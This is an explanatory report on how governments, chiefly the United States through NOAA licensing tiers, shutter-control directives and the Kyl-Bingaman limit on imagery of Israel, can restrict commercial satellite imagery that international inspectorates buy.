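# Government control over commercial satellite imagery bought by international inspectorates

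## What is commercial satellite imagery, and where can a government step in before it reaches the buyer?

Commercial satellite imagery consists of images of the Earth that privately operated satellites collect and companies sell. Until the 1990s, only governments had satellite pictures sharp enough to show single buildings clearly. The United States opened the business to private firms with a 1992 law, and in 1999 the US company Space Imaging launched the first fully commercial high-resolution satellite. Puccioni and Ashdown, in *Raising standards*, counted five such satellites worldwide in 2010 and nearly 50 in 2019, run by companies in eight countries. A satellite's operator is the company that decides what it images. The licensing state is the state whose law the operator must satisfy to run its satellites.

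Some buyers are inspectorates, international bodies that check whether states keep an agreement. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors can enter only the places that a state has agreed to open, and a state tends to put anything it wants to hide elsewhere, or to bar the inspectors altogether. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009. Four years later, as Puccioni and Ashdown recount, Western media used satellite images to report that a hot-water cooling line at the country's plutonium reactor was active, a concrete sign that the reactor was running. North Korea then tried to conceal the line.

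An inspectorate could instead borrow images from a state's intelligence service, but then the lender chooses the place, date and picture, and the borrower cannot know what the lender withheld. *A fragile transparency* (Witjes and Olbrich, 2017) cites Kathleen Vogel's study of the images that US officials showed the UN Security Council as evidence of biological weapons. Millions of people saw those images on television, but very few could judge whether they were valid. Buying images lets the inspectorate make those choices itself, to the extent that governments allow the sale. An agreement to limit AI data centres would create the same need for imagery, since the buildings, cooling equipment and construction progress are all visible from above.

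### Sensors, sharpness and revisit

Most commercial satellites carry optical sensors, which record reflected sunlight much as a camera does, so they need daylight and a clear sky. Radar satellites send out their own microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. The usual kind, synthetic aperture radar, combines echoes from many points along the orbit to produce images as sharp as those from a much larger antenna. Radar images do not look like photographs, and Puccioni and Ashdown note that interpreting them takes a trained analyst.

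Thermal sensors record the heat a surface gives off, which can help show whether a plant is running. Their images are much coarser than visible-light images because thermal infrared has a wavelength around twenty times as long, and the smallest detail a given telescope can resolve grows in proportion to wavelength. Short-wave infrared has a wavelength between the two. BlackSky, a US operator, sells short-wave infrared images at a resolution of 1.2 metres for use at night or in low light.

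The sharpness of a satellite image is usually measured by its ground sample distance (GSD), the width of ground that one pixel covers, so a smaller number means a sharper image. The six WorldView Legion satellites of the US operator Vantor fly at 518 km. Looking straight down, they reach a GSD of 34 cm in black and white and 1.36 m in colour, according to *Vantor Satellite Constellation*, a university guide from the Polar Geospatial Center. Vantor markets this as "30 cm class". At 34 cm, a cooling unit the size of a shipping container, about 12 metres by 2.4, fills some 250 pixels, enough for an analyst to make out its shape and count the units beside it. At 3 metres it fills about three pixels, so an analyst may notice that something has appeared but could not say what it is.

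Revisit rate is the number of times an operator's satellites can image the same place in a given period. The table gives current figures for the three main US operators. Vantor's come from the company itself, BlackSky's from its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*), and Planet's from its product page and from NASA, which distributes some of Planet's data.

| Operator | GSD | Highest revisit rate |
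|---|---|---|
| Vantor | 30 cm class | 15 times a day |
| BlackSky | 35 cm | 15 times a day |
| Planet, high-resolution satellites (SkySat, Pelican) | 50 cm | 10 times a day (SkySat) |
| Planet, survey satellites (PlanetScope) | 3 m | once a day, covering all land |

These figures are best cases, since they are counts of chances to take a picture, and clouds can spoil several in one afternoon. BlackSky reaches its figure only in ideal conditions, and its frequent coverage runs between 59 degrees north and 59 degrees south, which excludes all of Finland and most of Norway and Sweden.

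Revisit also matters because anyone can predict an orbit. In April 2009 North Korea launched a rocket during the few minutes when Vantor's WorldView-1 was passing overhead. Puccioni and Ashdown suspect that North Korea wanted the publicity. A sensed state (the state whose territory appears in an image) could also use predicted pass times to keep things under a roof while the satellite goes by. Hiding things this way was easier with five satellites in orbit than it is now.

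### Who sells the images

Vantor was formerly DigitalGlobe and then part of Maxar. It was called Maxar Intelligence before it took its current name (Vantor, *Maxar Successfully Launches Fifth and Sixth WorldView Legion Satellites*, 2025), and many documents still use the old one. The private equity firm Advent International bought Maxar for $6.4 billion (NewSpace Index, *Maxar (WorldView Legion)*). Vantor (2026) has announced a further generation of satellites, including some in a 20 cm class, for which its product page gives a date of 2029.

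Planet, based in San Francisco, is known for imaging the Earth's whole land surface every day. The company refers to hundreds of satellites on its website, but Litwintschik (2026), in *Planet Labs' Open Satellite Feed*, found 97 on its public tracking list in September. Planet is adding high-resolution satellites to its fleet. Pelican-11 launched in July 2026, and Planet (2026) planned to start launching 30 cm-class Pelicans later in the year. BlackSky, based in Virginia, specialises in imaging particular sites frequently.

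All three companies need US licences. Outside the United States, Airbus Defence and Space runs high-resolution optical satellites under French law, and ICEYE, a Finnish company, runs radar satellites. The best-known Chinese seller is Chang Guang Satellite, or CG Satellite. Planet names Airbus and CG Satellite among its competitors in its report to investors for the quarter to April 2026, which the website Boardroom Alpha reproduces. It also lists the governments of India, South Korea and Taiwan, which sell images from their own satellites.

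Companies sometimes sell images from satellites they don't operate. Vantor also offers radar images from the US company Umbra and optical images from Satellogic, so one order form can cover satellites that different companies control.

### One order, from request to delivery

Suppose an inspectorate wants to see a large hall being built outside a city. Its analyst starts with the archive, the operator's store of images already taken, and filters it by place, date, cloud cover and viewing angle. Planet's own images go back to 2009, which may be enough to date the first earthworks. But apart from surveys like Planet's, an archive mostly holds images that somebody paid for. Witjes and Olbrich found that large customers, including the US government and Google, help determine which places operators image, and that later buyers seldom know who ordered an image or why.

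If the archive has nothing recent, the analyst orders a new image, which is called tasking. Tasking used to cost far more than buying from the archive. In 2017, Witjes and Olbrich reported typical minimum orders of 25 square kilometres from the archive and at least 100 for tasking, so a customer interested in one building had to pay for at least four times as much ground to get a new image. The gap has shrunk, at least for some products. SkyWatch's *Planet*, a reseller's price list, offers 50 cm SkySat images at $10 per square kilometre from the archive and $12 for tasking. The minimum is 25 square kilometres either way, so the smallest order costs $250 from the archive or $300 for tasking.

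A customer may order through a reseller such as SkyWatch or LAND INFO, whose *Vantor Worldview Legion 30cm Global High Resolution Satellite Imagery* service provides quotes for tasking and searches the archive for customers. Customers may also order directly from the operator, as BlackSky's can in a web browser. The operator's software then determines which satellite will pass the site, when it will pass, and how the order ranks against others. BlackSky sells priority through pricing tiers, and during a crisis customers can pay a premium to move up the queue.

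A ground station sends the command to the satellite. On its next suitable pass, the satellite turns towards the site, takes the picture and stores the data until it can transmit to a ground station. Many of these stations belong to other firms; according to the Planet filing on Boardroom Alpha, third parties maintain more than a dozen. Software then corrects for the viewing angle and the terrain, and often merges the sharp black-and-white image with the coarser colour one, before the customer gets the file. Vantor says its images can reach a ground station in as little as 15 minutes after they are taken, and BlackSky averages under 90 minutes from order to delivery.

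Some customers skip much of this process. A data sheet from the aerospace company L3Harris (2025) describes a "direct access" arrangement for the Legion satellites, in which customers send tasking orders from their own sites and receive the images there, using their own encryption keys. Planet (2026) announced a contract that goes further, giving Germany exclusive tasking of dedicated satellites. BlackSky will sell a customer the satellite itself. Planet and BlackSky single out governments as the buyers for such deals.

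### Where a state can act

A government can step in when it licenses the satellite operator, years before a buyer orders imagery. In the United States, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) issues the licence under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020). NOAA can consult the Departments of Defense and State before it decides, and an operator must seek approval again when material facts in its licence change.

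Satellite operators also need permission to use radio frequencies, both at home and abroad. According to the Planet filing on Boardroom Alpha, the company or its suppliers must hold a licence in every country where they download images, and its stations in Canada need approval from the Canadian foreign ministry. BlackSky deals with New Zealand's space agency as well as with NOAA. A country that hosts one ground station can therefore cause some trouble. An operator with a dozen other stations can probably work around it, but no operator can work around the loss of its main licence.

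The licence also lets the US government intervene in individual image orders. Shutter control is its legal power to require an operator to stop or limit collecting or distributing images, which it exercises by issuing a limited-operations directive. Satellites in the lowest licence tier, whose images have foreign equivalents, are exempt from shutter control, according to National Law Review's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) Amends Licensing of Private Remote Sensing*.

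A government can stop an operator from collecting an image or only from distributing it. If the satellite never took the picture, nobody can recover what the site looked like that day. If the operator took it but may not sell it, the file still exists and may be released later, though that is of little use to an inspectorate unless it can wait.

A government can also limit distribution without banning it entirely. Witjes and Olbrich note that until the summer of 2014, US law forbade Vantor's predecessor, DigitalGlobe, to sell images showing detail finer than half a metre, although its satellites could capture it. Canada restricts some images by customer. When an image from the French SPOT satellites covers an area on a restricted list, a distributor in Canada may supply it only to a government of the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New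 Zealand), unless the foreign ministry agrees to an exception. The ministry can change the list as it likes.

A government can also use its position as a customer to influence an operator, without a licence condition or a formal order. BlackSky's *Revenue* breakdown shows that US federal agencies paid $45.8 million of the $106.6 million it earned in 2025, foreign governments paid $58.0 million, and all other customers paid $2.8 million, under 3 per cent. Planet tells its investors that a government that objected to the capture of sensitive images could cut back its business with the company, and that many government contracts allow the customer to cancel at will. Ollie Ballinger, a lecturer who uses satellite images to study conflicts, argues in *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs 2026) that operators listen to informal requests from Washington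 because the US government is their biggest customer.

However, the US share of BlackSky's revenue fell from 60 per cent in 2024 to 43 per cent in 2025, according to its accounts, and foreign governments as a group now spend more. Governments still have leverage over the company, but it is spread among more of them. BlackSky also offers governments that are waiting for their own satellites first-priority tasking over their national and regional areas of interest. If an inspectorate ordered an image of such a country, that government's own orders might be filled first.

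Sanctions and export controls also restrict which customers an operator may deal with, and the terms of sale restrict what a buyer may do with the images. Some offers are open only to residents of listed countries, such as the *SkySat full archive and new tasking* collection, through which the European Space Agency (ESA) supplies Planet images. Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has also required Planet to obtain promises from certain partners that they will not pass sensitive data covered by the rule to parties linked to "countries of concern". Such conditions could be awkward for an inspectorate, whose staff come from many member states and which may have to share its findings with all of them.

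A state that is being photographed usually has none of these powers over a foreign operator, but it can complain to a state that does. The Planet filing on Boardroom Alpha mentions the company's images of missile silos and human rights abuses, and lists as a risk to investors the possibility that a government that dislikes such images might persuade regulators to curtail or suspend the company's operations.

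## How does US licensing allow the government to stop or limit imaging?

US regulators have less power to stop or limit imaging than they used to. Since 2020 they have been unable to add conditions to an existing licence unless the operator asks for a change or breaks the rules, and they need a court injunction to suspend one. They can still order an operator to temporarily stop or restrict imaging, a power known as shutter control, but only for satellites whose images have no foreign equivalent. Whether the government can stop an inspectorate's order therefore depends on which satellite would take the image.

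### From the 1992 Act to the 2020 rule

Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a state must authorise and continually supervise what its private companies do in space. For imaging satellites, the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 gave this task to the Secretary of Commerce, who delegated it to NOAA, a Commerce Department agency. The Act replaced a 1984 law that had required private operators to offer their images to all buyers on equal terms. As NOAA explained in the Federal Register (1997), Congress kept that duty for systems built largely with government money and let other operators follow normal commercial practice. Those other operators can therefore favour some customers or sell exclusively to one.

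NOAA introduced the shutter control condition in the first licence it issued under the Act. President Clinton refined it slightly in a March 1994 directive, and NOAA kept it in every licence. The Secretary of Commerce could invoke it after the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State advised that national security, international obligations or foreign policy might be compromised. NOAA could also add a clause requiring the operator, on request, to continue supplying the images to the US government alone, over an encrypted link. The current rule has no standard condition of that kind.

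In 1997 NOAA proposed criteria for using the power to stop or limit imaging: a crisis or war that posed an "immediate and serious threat" to US or allied security, a crisis that seriously threatened relations with another country, and an adversary's ability to exploit the images. NOAA added that it would generally not restrict distribution if comparable images were on sale from foreign satellites. Only this last criterion survives in the current rule, and the rest of the rule depends on it.

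President George W. Bush issued a new directive in April 2003, which the Aerospace Corporation (2018) still described as the basis of national policy, and NOAA updated its rule in 2006. Under the 2006 rule, officials from several departments worked out licence conditions among themselves, without public comment, and the conditions were permanent. When Commerce abandoned this approach, it wrote in the commentary published with the 2020 text of the Code of Federal Regulations that the approach had worked while US companies had few competitors. In 2006 there were 25 US licences and roughly 29 foreign systems. By 2020 foreign operators had launched or planned more than 250 others. US radar operators could not sell images sharper than half a metre, while some foreign competitors were selling them at 24 centimetres. The limit did little for national security, since buyers could get sharper images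 abroad, and Commerce suspected that such limits had pushed some companies to set up overseas.

President Trump ordered a review of the licensing rules in May 2018. Commerce's first proposal, in 2019, would have sorted satellites by their risk to national security. Companies objected that almost every commercial system would count as high-risk, and many warned that such a rigid rule could set the industry back, perhaps by decades. Commerce then dropped this approach and asked instead whether a restriction could work at all. The resulting rule, Part 960 of title 15, took effect on 20 July 2020. The Code of Federal Regulations showed no amendments to Part 960 as of 6 August 2026, so the changes of the past six years are in individual licences.

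### Who needs a licence

Any operator that runs its satellites from within the United States needs a US licence, whatever its nationality. "US persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents and companies organised under US law, need one wherever they run their satellites from, and they cannot avoid this requirement by acting through a subsidiary.

Whether a company needs a licence depends on whether it has the final say over what the instrument records. In Commerce's examples, a company that rents out a ground station or carries someone else's camera on its satellite needs no licence of its own, because it only passes on commands. The licensee must make sure that such contractors obey the licence conditions, and may not use them if it can't. Commerce must give approval before an operator transfers a satellite to a foreign buyer who will run it from abroad, and the US licence ends after the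 transfer.

A licence does not list the operator's customers. The Commerce Department's commentary on the Code of Federal Regulations gives the example of an operator that contracts to deliver images to a foreign company or government through a cloud service, which it can do without asking or telling the department. The same reasoning covers an inspectorate in Vienna. But if the buyer wants the satellite to transmit straight to its own ground station, the licence has to list that station, and adding one requires approval, which can take 60 days. Some customers buy this "direct access" for speed, and the regulator therefore learns about them before they receive any images.

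### The three tiers

The department sorts each satellite system into one of three tiers, according to who else sells comparable images.

| Tier | Who else offers comparable images | Limited-operations directives | Temporary conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sources without a US licence, mainly foreign | Exempt | None |
| 2 | Only other US licensees | Must comply | None |
| 3 | Nobody | Must comply | Possible |

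A US directive can keep an image off the market only if every company that could sell it is under US jurisdiction. If a foreign company sells an equivalent image, the US operator would lose a customer, who would get the image anyway.

Two images are comparable if one could replace the other in the market. Officials weigh sharpness, revisit rate, the wavelengths recorded, the time of day and any restrictions that foreign governments impose, among other things. They judge a satellite by what it can do, so promising to sell only 5-metre images does not help an operator whose satellite can take 1-metre ones. Images from elsewhere count as available if a private buyer can obtain them readily and consistently, including those that foreign governments give away, such as the European Union's Sentinel images. NOAA's *Remote Sensing License Tiering* (2023) sets out the test alongside foreign benchmarks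 for the second quarter of that year. Each tier applies to a system, so one company can have satellites in different tiers.

Systems move to lower tiers as foreign technology improves. A system moves up only if its operator requests a licence change, such as permission for a better camera, that puts it in a higher tier. Commerce gives the example of a US satellite in Tier 1 because a single foreign competitor offers the same images. If that competitor goes out of business, the satellite stays in Tier 1, even though a directive would now be effective.

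One weakness of this scheme is that the Defense and State Departments can ask Commerce to reconsider a tier and can take the dispute to an interagency committee. They may raise security or foreign policy concerns unrelated to what is on the market, so a system with foreign equivalents could in principle end up in Tier 2. However, the request has to come from an assistant secretary or someone more senior.

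Operators in all tiers must report launches and faults within seven days, certify every October that the facts in their licence are still true, and admit inspectors at 48 hours' notice. All licences also limit sharp images of Israel and oblige the operator to offer a government images of its own territory on request. The licensee must also operate "in such manner as to preserve the national security of the United States", but only as the licence's other conditions specify. No other condition in a Tier 1 licence would allow a shutdown, so the government cannot order one under this condition either.

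Tier 2 and Tier 3 operators must be ready to obey a directive at any time. They must name a contact and a deputy, and be able to encrypt their commands to the satellite and any data the directive specifies, using keys of at least 256 bits. Officials may test an operator's readiness by telling it to act as though a directive had just arrived, and an operator that fails the test is in breach of its licence. Commerce understood that some systems cannot switch encryption on and off, and expected their operators to encrypt all the time.

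### Temporary conditions, and what NOAA removed in 2023

A Tier 3 system can do something no other commercial satellite can, and the government may want time to prepare for it. Once Commerce puts a system in this tier, the Secretaries of Defense and State have 21 days to propose temporary conditions. Commerce is supposed to draft the least restrictive version it can, considering factors such as whether the risk is "specific and compelling", whether the condition would work, and whether the government could protect itself in some other way. The rule weakens this test by obliging Commerce to accept Defense's or State's determinations on these points as final. If Commerce disagrees, it has to raise the matter through the interagency committees.

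A temporary condition can last up to one year from when the government first obtains images good enough to evaluate the system. Commerce can extend it twice, by a year each time. Any extension beyond those three years requires the Secretary of Defense or State to personally request it and show that the need persists. The rule sets no limit on the number of these requests.

The first conditions reached the three-year mark on 19 July 2023. According to the Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses* (2023), NOAA removed 39 of them, including all those on radar satellites that use the X band, which is commonly used for sharp images. The US radar operator Umbra could then sell images at 16 centimetres, when its old licence had limited it to 25, according to a report quoted in Behind the Black's *NOAA lifts many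 restrictions on the release of commercial Earth observation images*. A Commerce official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the Defense Department had not made a compelling case for keeping the conditions.

NOAA retained a small number of restrictions at the Secretary of Defense's request, and the Secretary has to renew them every year. For certain imaging modes, NOAA also reduced the restricted area to less than 1 per cent of the Earth's surface. One per cent is about 5.1 million square kilometres, and even a tenth of that is about the size of Spain. Breaking Defense noted that NOAA did not publish a detailed list of the restrictions it had removed, and SpaceNews reported that it did not specify how many licences were involved. An inspectorate could not tell from the announcement whether a site it cared about was still restricted.

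ExecutiveGov describes a Commerce Department plan to put time limits on repeat imaging of places on a "Persistent Imaging Location List". The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies feared that satellites with a high revisit rate would reveal changes in activity at important national security sites. The limits would be especially awkward for an inspectorate, which buys imagery to detect such changes. NOAA removed some of the conditions on rapid revisits in 2023, but evidently not all. Conditions like these are in the licence from the start, so they take effect without any directive.

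### Issuing a directive, step by step

Section IV(D) of an April 2017 memorandum of understanding sets out the procedure for a limited-operations directive. The parties to the memorandum, which is an appendix to Part 960, are the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and the Interior and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. If they revise it, the 2017 version still applies to operators until Commerce also changes the rule.

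The Secretary of Defense starts the process if the concern is national security, and the Secretary of State starts it if the concern is an international obligation or foreign policy. The Secretary of Defense consults the Director of National Intelligence and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Officials from the departments then try to agree on what to restrict, and they must leave enough time for the Secretary of Commerce to speak personally to the other Secretary if they can't agree. In an emergency, the Secretary of Defense or State can skip the consultation with Commerce.

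Only the Secretary, or an acting Secretary, can make the final determination. When NOAA proposed this arrangement in the Federal Register, it explained that only the highest levels of government should invoke the power, and that they should consider what an interruption would cost the operator. So a general who dislikes an image can ask a company to withhold it but cannot order the company to do so.

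The restriction should cover the "smallest area" and last for the "shortest period necessary" to protect the interest at stake. The memorandum uses the word "should" and sets no maximum area or duration. Officials must also consider alternatives to a complete ban, if the operator can carry them out. They can have the operator delay the images, lower their quality, narrow the satellite's field of view, obscure part of the picture or encrypt the data.

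These alternatives would affect an inspectorate very differently. If it is following the construction of a large building, a two-week delay matters little, but lower image quality could seriously hinder its work if its analyst can no longer count the cooling units. Encryption stops anyone without the key from reading the image, so for a foreign customer it may amount to a ban.

The Secretary of Defense or State sends the determination to Commerce, with a description of the interest at risk, and Commerce must notify the operators immediately. The Secretary of Commerce must impose the restriction even if he or she disagrees with it, and can object only at the same time, by writing to the other Secretary and to the President's national security and science advisers. The national security adviser may then convene the department heads and, if they can't agree, refer the matter to the President.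 The memorandum asks for all efforts to settle the dispute within seven working days of its reaching the advisers, and the images cannot be sold in the meantime.

Section IV(D) has no step for ending a directive. A temporary condition on a Tier 3 licence expires unless somebody justifies keeping it, but a directive has no fixed term and no scheduled review. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported that when NOAA issued an earlier version of the rule in 2000, Mark Brender of the operator Space Imaging complained that there was no mechanism for reversing a limitation once the government had imposed it.

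### What an operator can contest

An operator that ignores a directive risks civil penalties, the seizure of property under a warrant, and an injunction that suspends or ends its licence. It has few good legal options for challenging a directive. Section 960.18 of the Code of Federal Regulations lists the decisions that an operator can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce within 21 days, such as the refusal of a licence, the choice of tier or the imposition of a licence condition, but directives are not on the list. An operator could argue that a directive amounts to a new condition, but Commerce could reply that the licence already included the duty to obey directives.

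Even an operator that won this point would still be subject to § 960.18(c), which rules out an appeal to the extent that it involves military or foreign affairs functions. Commerce's commentary on the Code of Federal Regulations attributes this exception to the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how US agencies make decisions. In the commentary's example, an operator facing a temporary condition on a Tier 3 licence could appeal on the ground that officials had skipped a required step, but could not dispute the military reason for the condition. By analogy, an operator probably could not appeal on the ground that a directive covered too large an area, because the size of the area depends on the military threat. The operator could not rely on the memorandum either, because its last clause states that it creates no legally enforceable rights.

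The operator's best chance is probably to challenge its tier assignment. If it can show that a foreign company now sells comparable images, its system belongs in Tier 1 and the directive no longer applies to it. Whether comparable images are on sale is mostly a commercial question, so the military exception should matter less. But the challenge requires a hearing, a recommendation and then a decision by the Secretary, who has no deadline, so the crisis may end before the Secretary decides. After that decision, the operator can go to court.

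### One directive, two operators

Suppose an inspectorate has ordered images of a large hall from two US operators. The first has optical satellites with a GSD of 50 cm. Foreign companies sell comparable images, so the system is in Tier 1. The second has a radar satellite that produces sharper images than any other radar satellite on the market, which puts it in Tier 3. Fighting breaks out nearby before either operator has delivered. The Secretary of Defense determines that fresh images of a 20-kilometre square around the site would endanger US troops, and that operators must withhold them for 14 days. Commerce issues the directive.

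The optical operator has no duty to stop or limit imaging, because its licence doesn't mention directives and Commerce cannot now add a condition that does. If the sky is clear, the operator takes the picture and the inspectorate receives it on the usual schedule, at full resolution. The government could still ask the company to withhold the image, but compliance would be voluntary.

The radar operator has to comply at once. It must encrypt the data the directive specifies and let Commerce officials into any part of its system without the normal 48 hours' notice. It may still take the picture, because this directive limits only distribution, but the inspectorate gets the image two weeks late.

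If the Secretary had banned collection instead, there would be no image to release later. An order to reduce quality would have let the inspectorate receive a coarser image on time. The directive could also apply to an image taken the day before but not yet delivered, because the licence condition covers distribution as well as collection. It would not apply to images already on the inspectorate's own computers, because only licensees have to obey it.

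During those two weeks the inspectorate has the optical image, but no images from this operator taken at night or through cloud. It may not know why, because neither Part 960 nor the memorandum requires anyone to tell a customer that a directive exists, and a late image could just as well be the result of a long queue.

### No formal directive so far

As of May 2026, the government had never formally invoked shutter control, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026). By then, the US and Israeli war with Iran had lasted some ten weeks, and several US operators were already restricting images of the region. Breaking Defense's *Nowhere to hide* (2026) had reported in April that Washington had issued no direct orders and was quietly urging companies to limit access. In November, Ballinger and Toombs still described pressure on companies and how the companies responded to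 requests. It is unclear what would prompt a formal order, since a war in which Iran was striking US bases apparently did not.

The United States has imposed legally binding limits on commercial imaging through the terms of licences. These include the former half-metre limit on radar images and the Tier 3 conditions that remain. In a crisis, however, the government has preferred to buy up images or ask operators to withhold them.

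The rules suggest some reasons why the government prefers requests to directives. A Cabinet member must personally decide on a directive and identify the interest at risk, and the directive should cover as little as possible. A request has none of these requirements. Directives also cannot apply to Tier 1 systems, so a government that wanted every US operator to hold back would have to ask some of them anyway. Commerce officials intended directives to be rare. Slides from the Office of Space Commerce include "hyper-tailored shutter control for emergencies" in the thinking behind the 2020 rule. The power may still matter even though nobody has used it, because a Tier 2 or Tier 3 operator that receives a request knows that an order could follow.

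Articles of War's *From Imagery to Targeting* (2026), by the defence researcher Raoul Cardellini Leipertz, argues that decisions to withhold images in wartime should not rest on companies' judgement alone. It proposes that governments write them into licence conditions, give themselves emergency powers to modify licences, or issue formal directions. This would help customers somewhat, because a directive comes with a stated reason and a standard for its scope and duration. But emergency powers to modify licences would bring back what Commerce abolished in 2020 and could extend to the Tier 1 satellites that are now exempt, so inspectorates might get fewer images.

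### The First Amendment objection

American news organisations have objected to shutter control since it was introduced. Their main argument is that it is a prior restraint, a government order that stops publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. US courts very rarely allow prior restraints because the First Amendment protects freedom of speech and of the press. Editor & Publisher's *Eyes in the Sky* reported that the media considered it too vague to let officials block images that "might compromise" national security or foreign policy. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *NOAA considers new space sensing regulations* reported that the committee and the Radio-Television News Directors Association told NOAA in writing that government control of satellite images was inconsistent with the First Amendment.

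The news directors petitioned NOAA in 1988 to reopen its licensing rules. In its 1989 reply, NOAA accepted that restrictions on operators should be the least burdensome that would achieve their purpose. The "smallest area" and "shortest period" standard applies the same principle.

When NOAA revised its licensing rule in 2000, some commenters on the draft wanted tighter standards for shutter control, the government's power to stop or limit imaging. Some argued that the government should have to go before a judge first. NOAA replied in *Licensing of Private Land Remote-Sensing Space Systems* (2000) that its rule struck "an appropriate balance" between promoting the industry and protecting national security and foreign policy. It said that only the most senior officials could impose a limit, and that they would keep it narrow and brief and consider alternatives such as a delay.

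This reply covers who decides and how much they may restrict, but not why a judge should have no part in the decision or how serious a threat must be. Via Satellite (2000) reported a similar complaint from industry sources, that the rule set no standards for how political appointees would decide that a threat existed. The criteria NOAA proposed in 1997 at least required a crisis or an immediate threat in some cases, though commenters called them too vague. The current text of Part 960 is no better, referring only to "periods of increased concerns for national security" and to what is necessary for international obligations or foreign policy.

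The government has a better argument than the one it gave in 2000. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, a directive is largely shielded from a First Amendment challenge because it is addressed to a licensed company, not a newspaper. A newspaper that already has the image may still print it. The distinction is blurred, however, because operators are also publishers of a sort. Vantor's News Bureau, for example, gives images to the media for free, and an order to withhold those would come close to an order not to publish.

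The 2020 rule narrowed the dispute by exempting every image with a foreign equivalent, but it did not settle the rest. The government has never issued a directive, so no court has ruled on one. An operator that withholds images at an official's request has no order to challenge.

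## What did the US limit on sharp imagery of Israel do, and what remains of it?

US operators may not sell images of Israel sharper than those foreign companies sell. From 1998 to July 2020 the Commerce Department set this limit at a GSD of 2 metres, often too coarse to tell a house from a shed. It is now 0.4 metres, which hides far less. Unlike shutter control, which the government has never formally used, this limit has applied continuously for 28 years.

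### The law and its origin

The limit comes from the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, which Senators Jon Kyl and Jeff Bingaman sponsored in 1996. It is Section 1064 of Public Law 104-201, the US defence authorisation act for 1997, and its heading is *Prohibition on Collection and Release of Detailed Satellite Imagery Relating to Israel*. Under part (a), a US agency may license a company to collect or distribute satellite images of Israel only if the images are "no more detailed or precise" than those "available from commercial sources". Part (b) bars the government from declassifying its own spy satellite images of Israel if they are sharper than those on sale.

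The fullest history of the amendment is in *Higher resolution satellite imagery of Israel and Palestine* (2018), by the Oxford archaeologists Zerbini and Fradley. In 1994 the US company Eyeglass announced plans for a ground station in Riyadh, which would have given Saudi Arabia sharp images of the whole Middle East. Israel lobbied against the plan for months, members of Congress wrote letters of concern, and in May 1995 the company promised not to image Israel at all.

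President Clinton had ordered the release of more than 860,000 old spy satellite images. On 25 June 1996 the Israeli newspaper Yediot Aharonot printed one of them, a 1971 picture of the Dimona nuclear reactor, on its front page. Kyl introduced the amendment the next day, and the Senate passed it by voice vote, according to Aviation Week's *Senate provision stops sale of high resolution imagery of Israel*.

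Israeli officials had reportedly asked for a fixed limit of 3 metres. Congress tied the limit to the market instead, so that US companies could keep up with foreign competitors.

### How the law became a number

The amendment gives no resolution figure and does not specify whose commercial sources count, but NOAA counts only those outside the United States. In November 1996 NOAA accepted a limit of 1 metre, because officials considered Russia's 2-metre film as good as 1-metre digital images. In July 1998 the State and Commerce Departments changed the limit to 2 metres, having decided that nobody abroad was reliably selling 1-metre images. By 2000 Space Imaging was selling 0.82-metre images of everywhere except Israel.

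The limit is now a standard licence condition, § 960.8(i) of the Code of Federal Regulations. It forbids a licensee to distribute data or products showing the State of Israel at a finer resolution than the one Commerce last specified in the Federal Register. Commerce can therefore change the limit by publishing a notice, without amending the rule or any licence. The condition applies in all three licence tiers, so it covers even satellites that are exempt from shutter control.

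The condition covers only distribution, so an operator can take and keep the sharper picture. To sell it, the operator merges small pixels into larger ones. Zerbini and Fradley compared Google Earth images of two archaeological sites 35 kilometres apart. The image of the site in Jordan appeared at full sharpness, while the image of the site in Jericho had probably been just as sharp before the operator reduced its resolution to about 2 metres.

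Jericho is in the West Bank, which the amendment does not mention. In practice, regulators and companies have applied the limit there and in Gaza and the Golan Heights. Joe Morrison of the radar operator Umbra told the space news site Payload in 2023 that if a corner of an image includes Israel, the company applies the limit to the whole image, even if the rest shows Lebanon or Egypt.

Israel is the only country with such a limit, NOAA confirmed to Quartz (*The US restricts sales of satellite images over just one state*). US territory has no equivalent protection. But Congress could write the same test for any other country, or for a class of sites such as data centres.

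### What 2-metre images left out

An object 10 metres by 4, about the size of a mobile home, covers 40 square metres. At a GSD of 2 metres, each pixel covers 4 square metres, so the object fills about 10 pixels. At 0.4 metres, each pixel covers 0.16 square metres, so the object fills about 250. A GSD five times finer gives the analyst 25 times as many pixels because the number of pixels grows with the square of the improvement.

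Hagit Ofran of Peace Now, an Israeli group that monitors settlements, said in Israel Hayom's *High-res satellite images could help Hezbollah, Hamas target Israel* that the old images made it hard to tell "a new house" from "just a chicken coop". Zerbini and Fradley worked for EAMENA, a project that uses satellite images to monitor endangered archaeological sites. In images with a GSD of 2 metres, they could see new buildings and expanding fields but not the pits that looters dig. A pit two metres across covers less than one pixel in those images, and about 20 pixels at a GSD of 0.4 metres.

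Under the old limit, an inspectorate's analysts would similarly have been unable to count the cooling units beside a data centre with any confidence. A unit the size of a shipping container fills about seven pixels at 2-metre resolution and about 180 at 0.4-metre resolution.

### Eight years behind the market

Zerbini and Fradley surveyed non-US operators' satellites and mapped how much of Israel and the Palestinian territories their archives covered. They found that images sharper than the US limit had been on sale since 2012. The table shows the main sources as of 2017. The second GSD is finer than the first because sellers resample their images, which adds pixels but no detail.

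| Satellites | Country | First launch | GSD as recorded | GSD as sold | Archive coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pléiades | France | 2011 | 0.7 m | 0.5 m | Israel and Palestinian territories, complete |
| Kompsat-3 | South Korea | 2012 | 0.7 m | 0.5 m | Israel and Palestinian territories, complete |
| Deimos-2 | Spain | 2014 | 1 m | 0.75 m | 26% of Israel, 44% of the West Bank |
| Kompsat-3A | South Korea | 2015 | 0.55 m | 0.4 m | 6% of Israel, 16% of the Palestinian territories |
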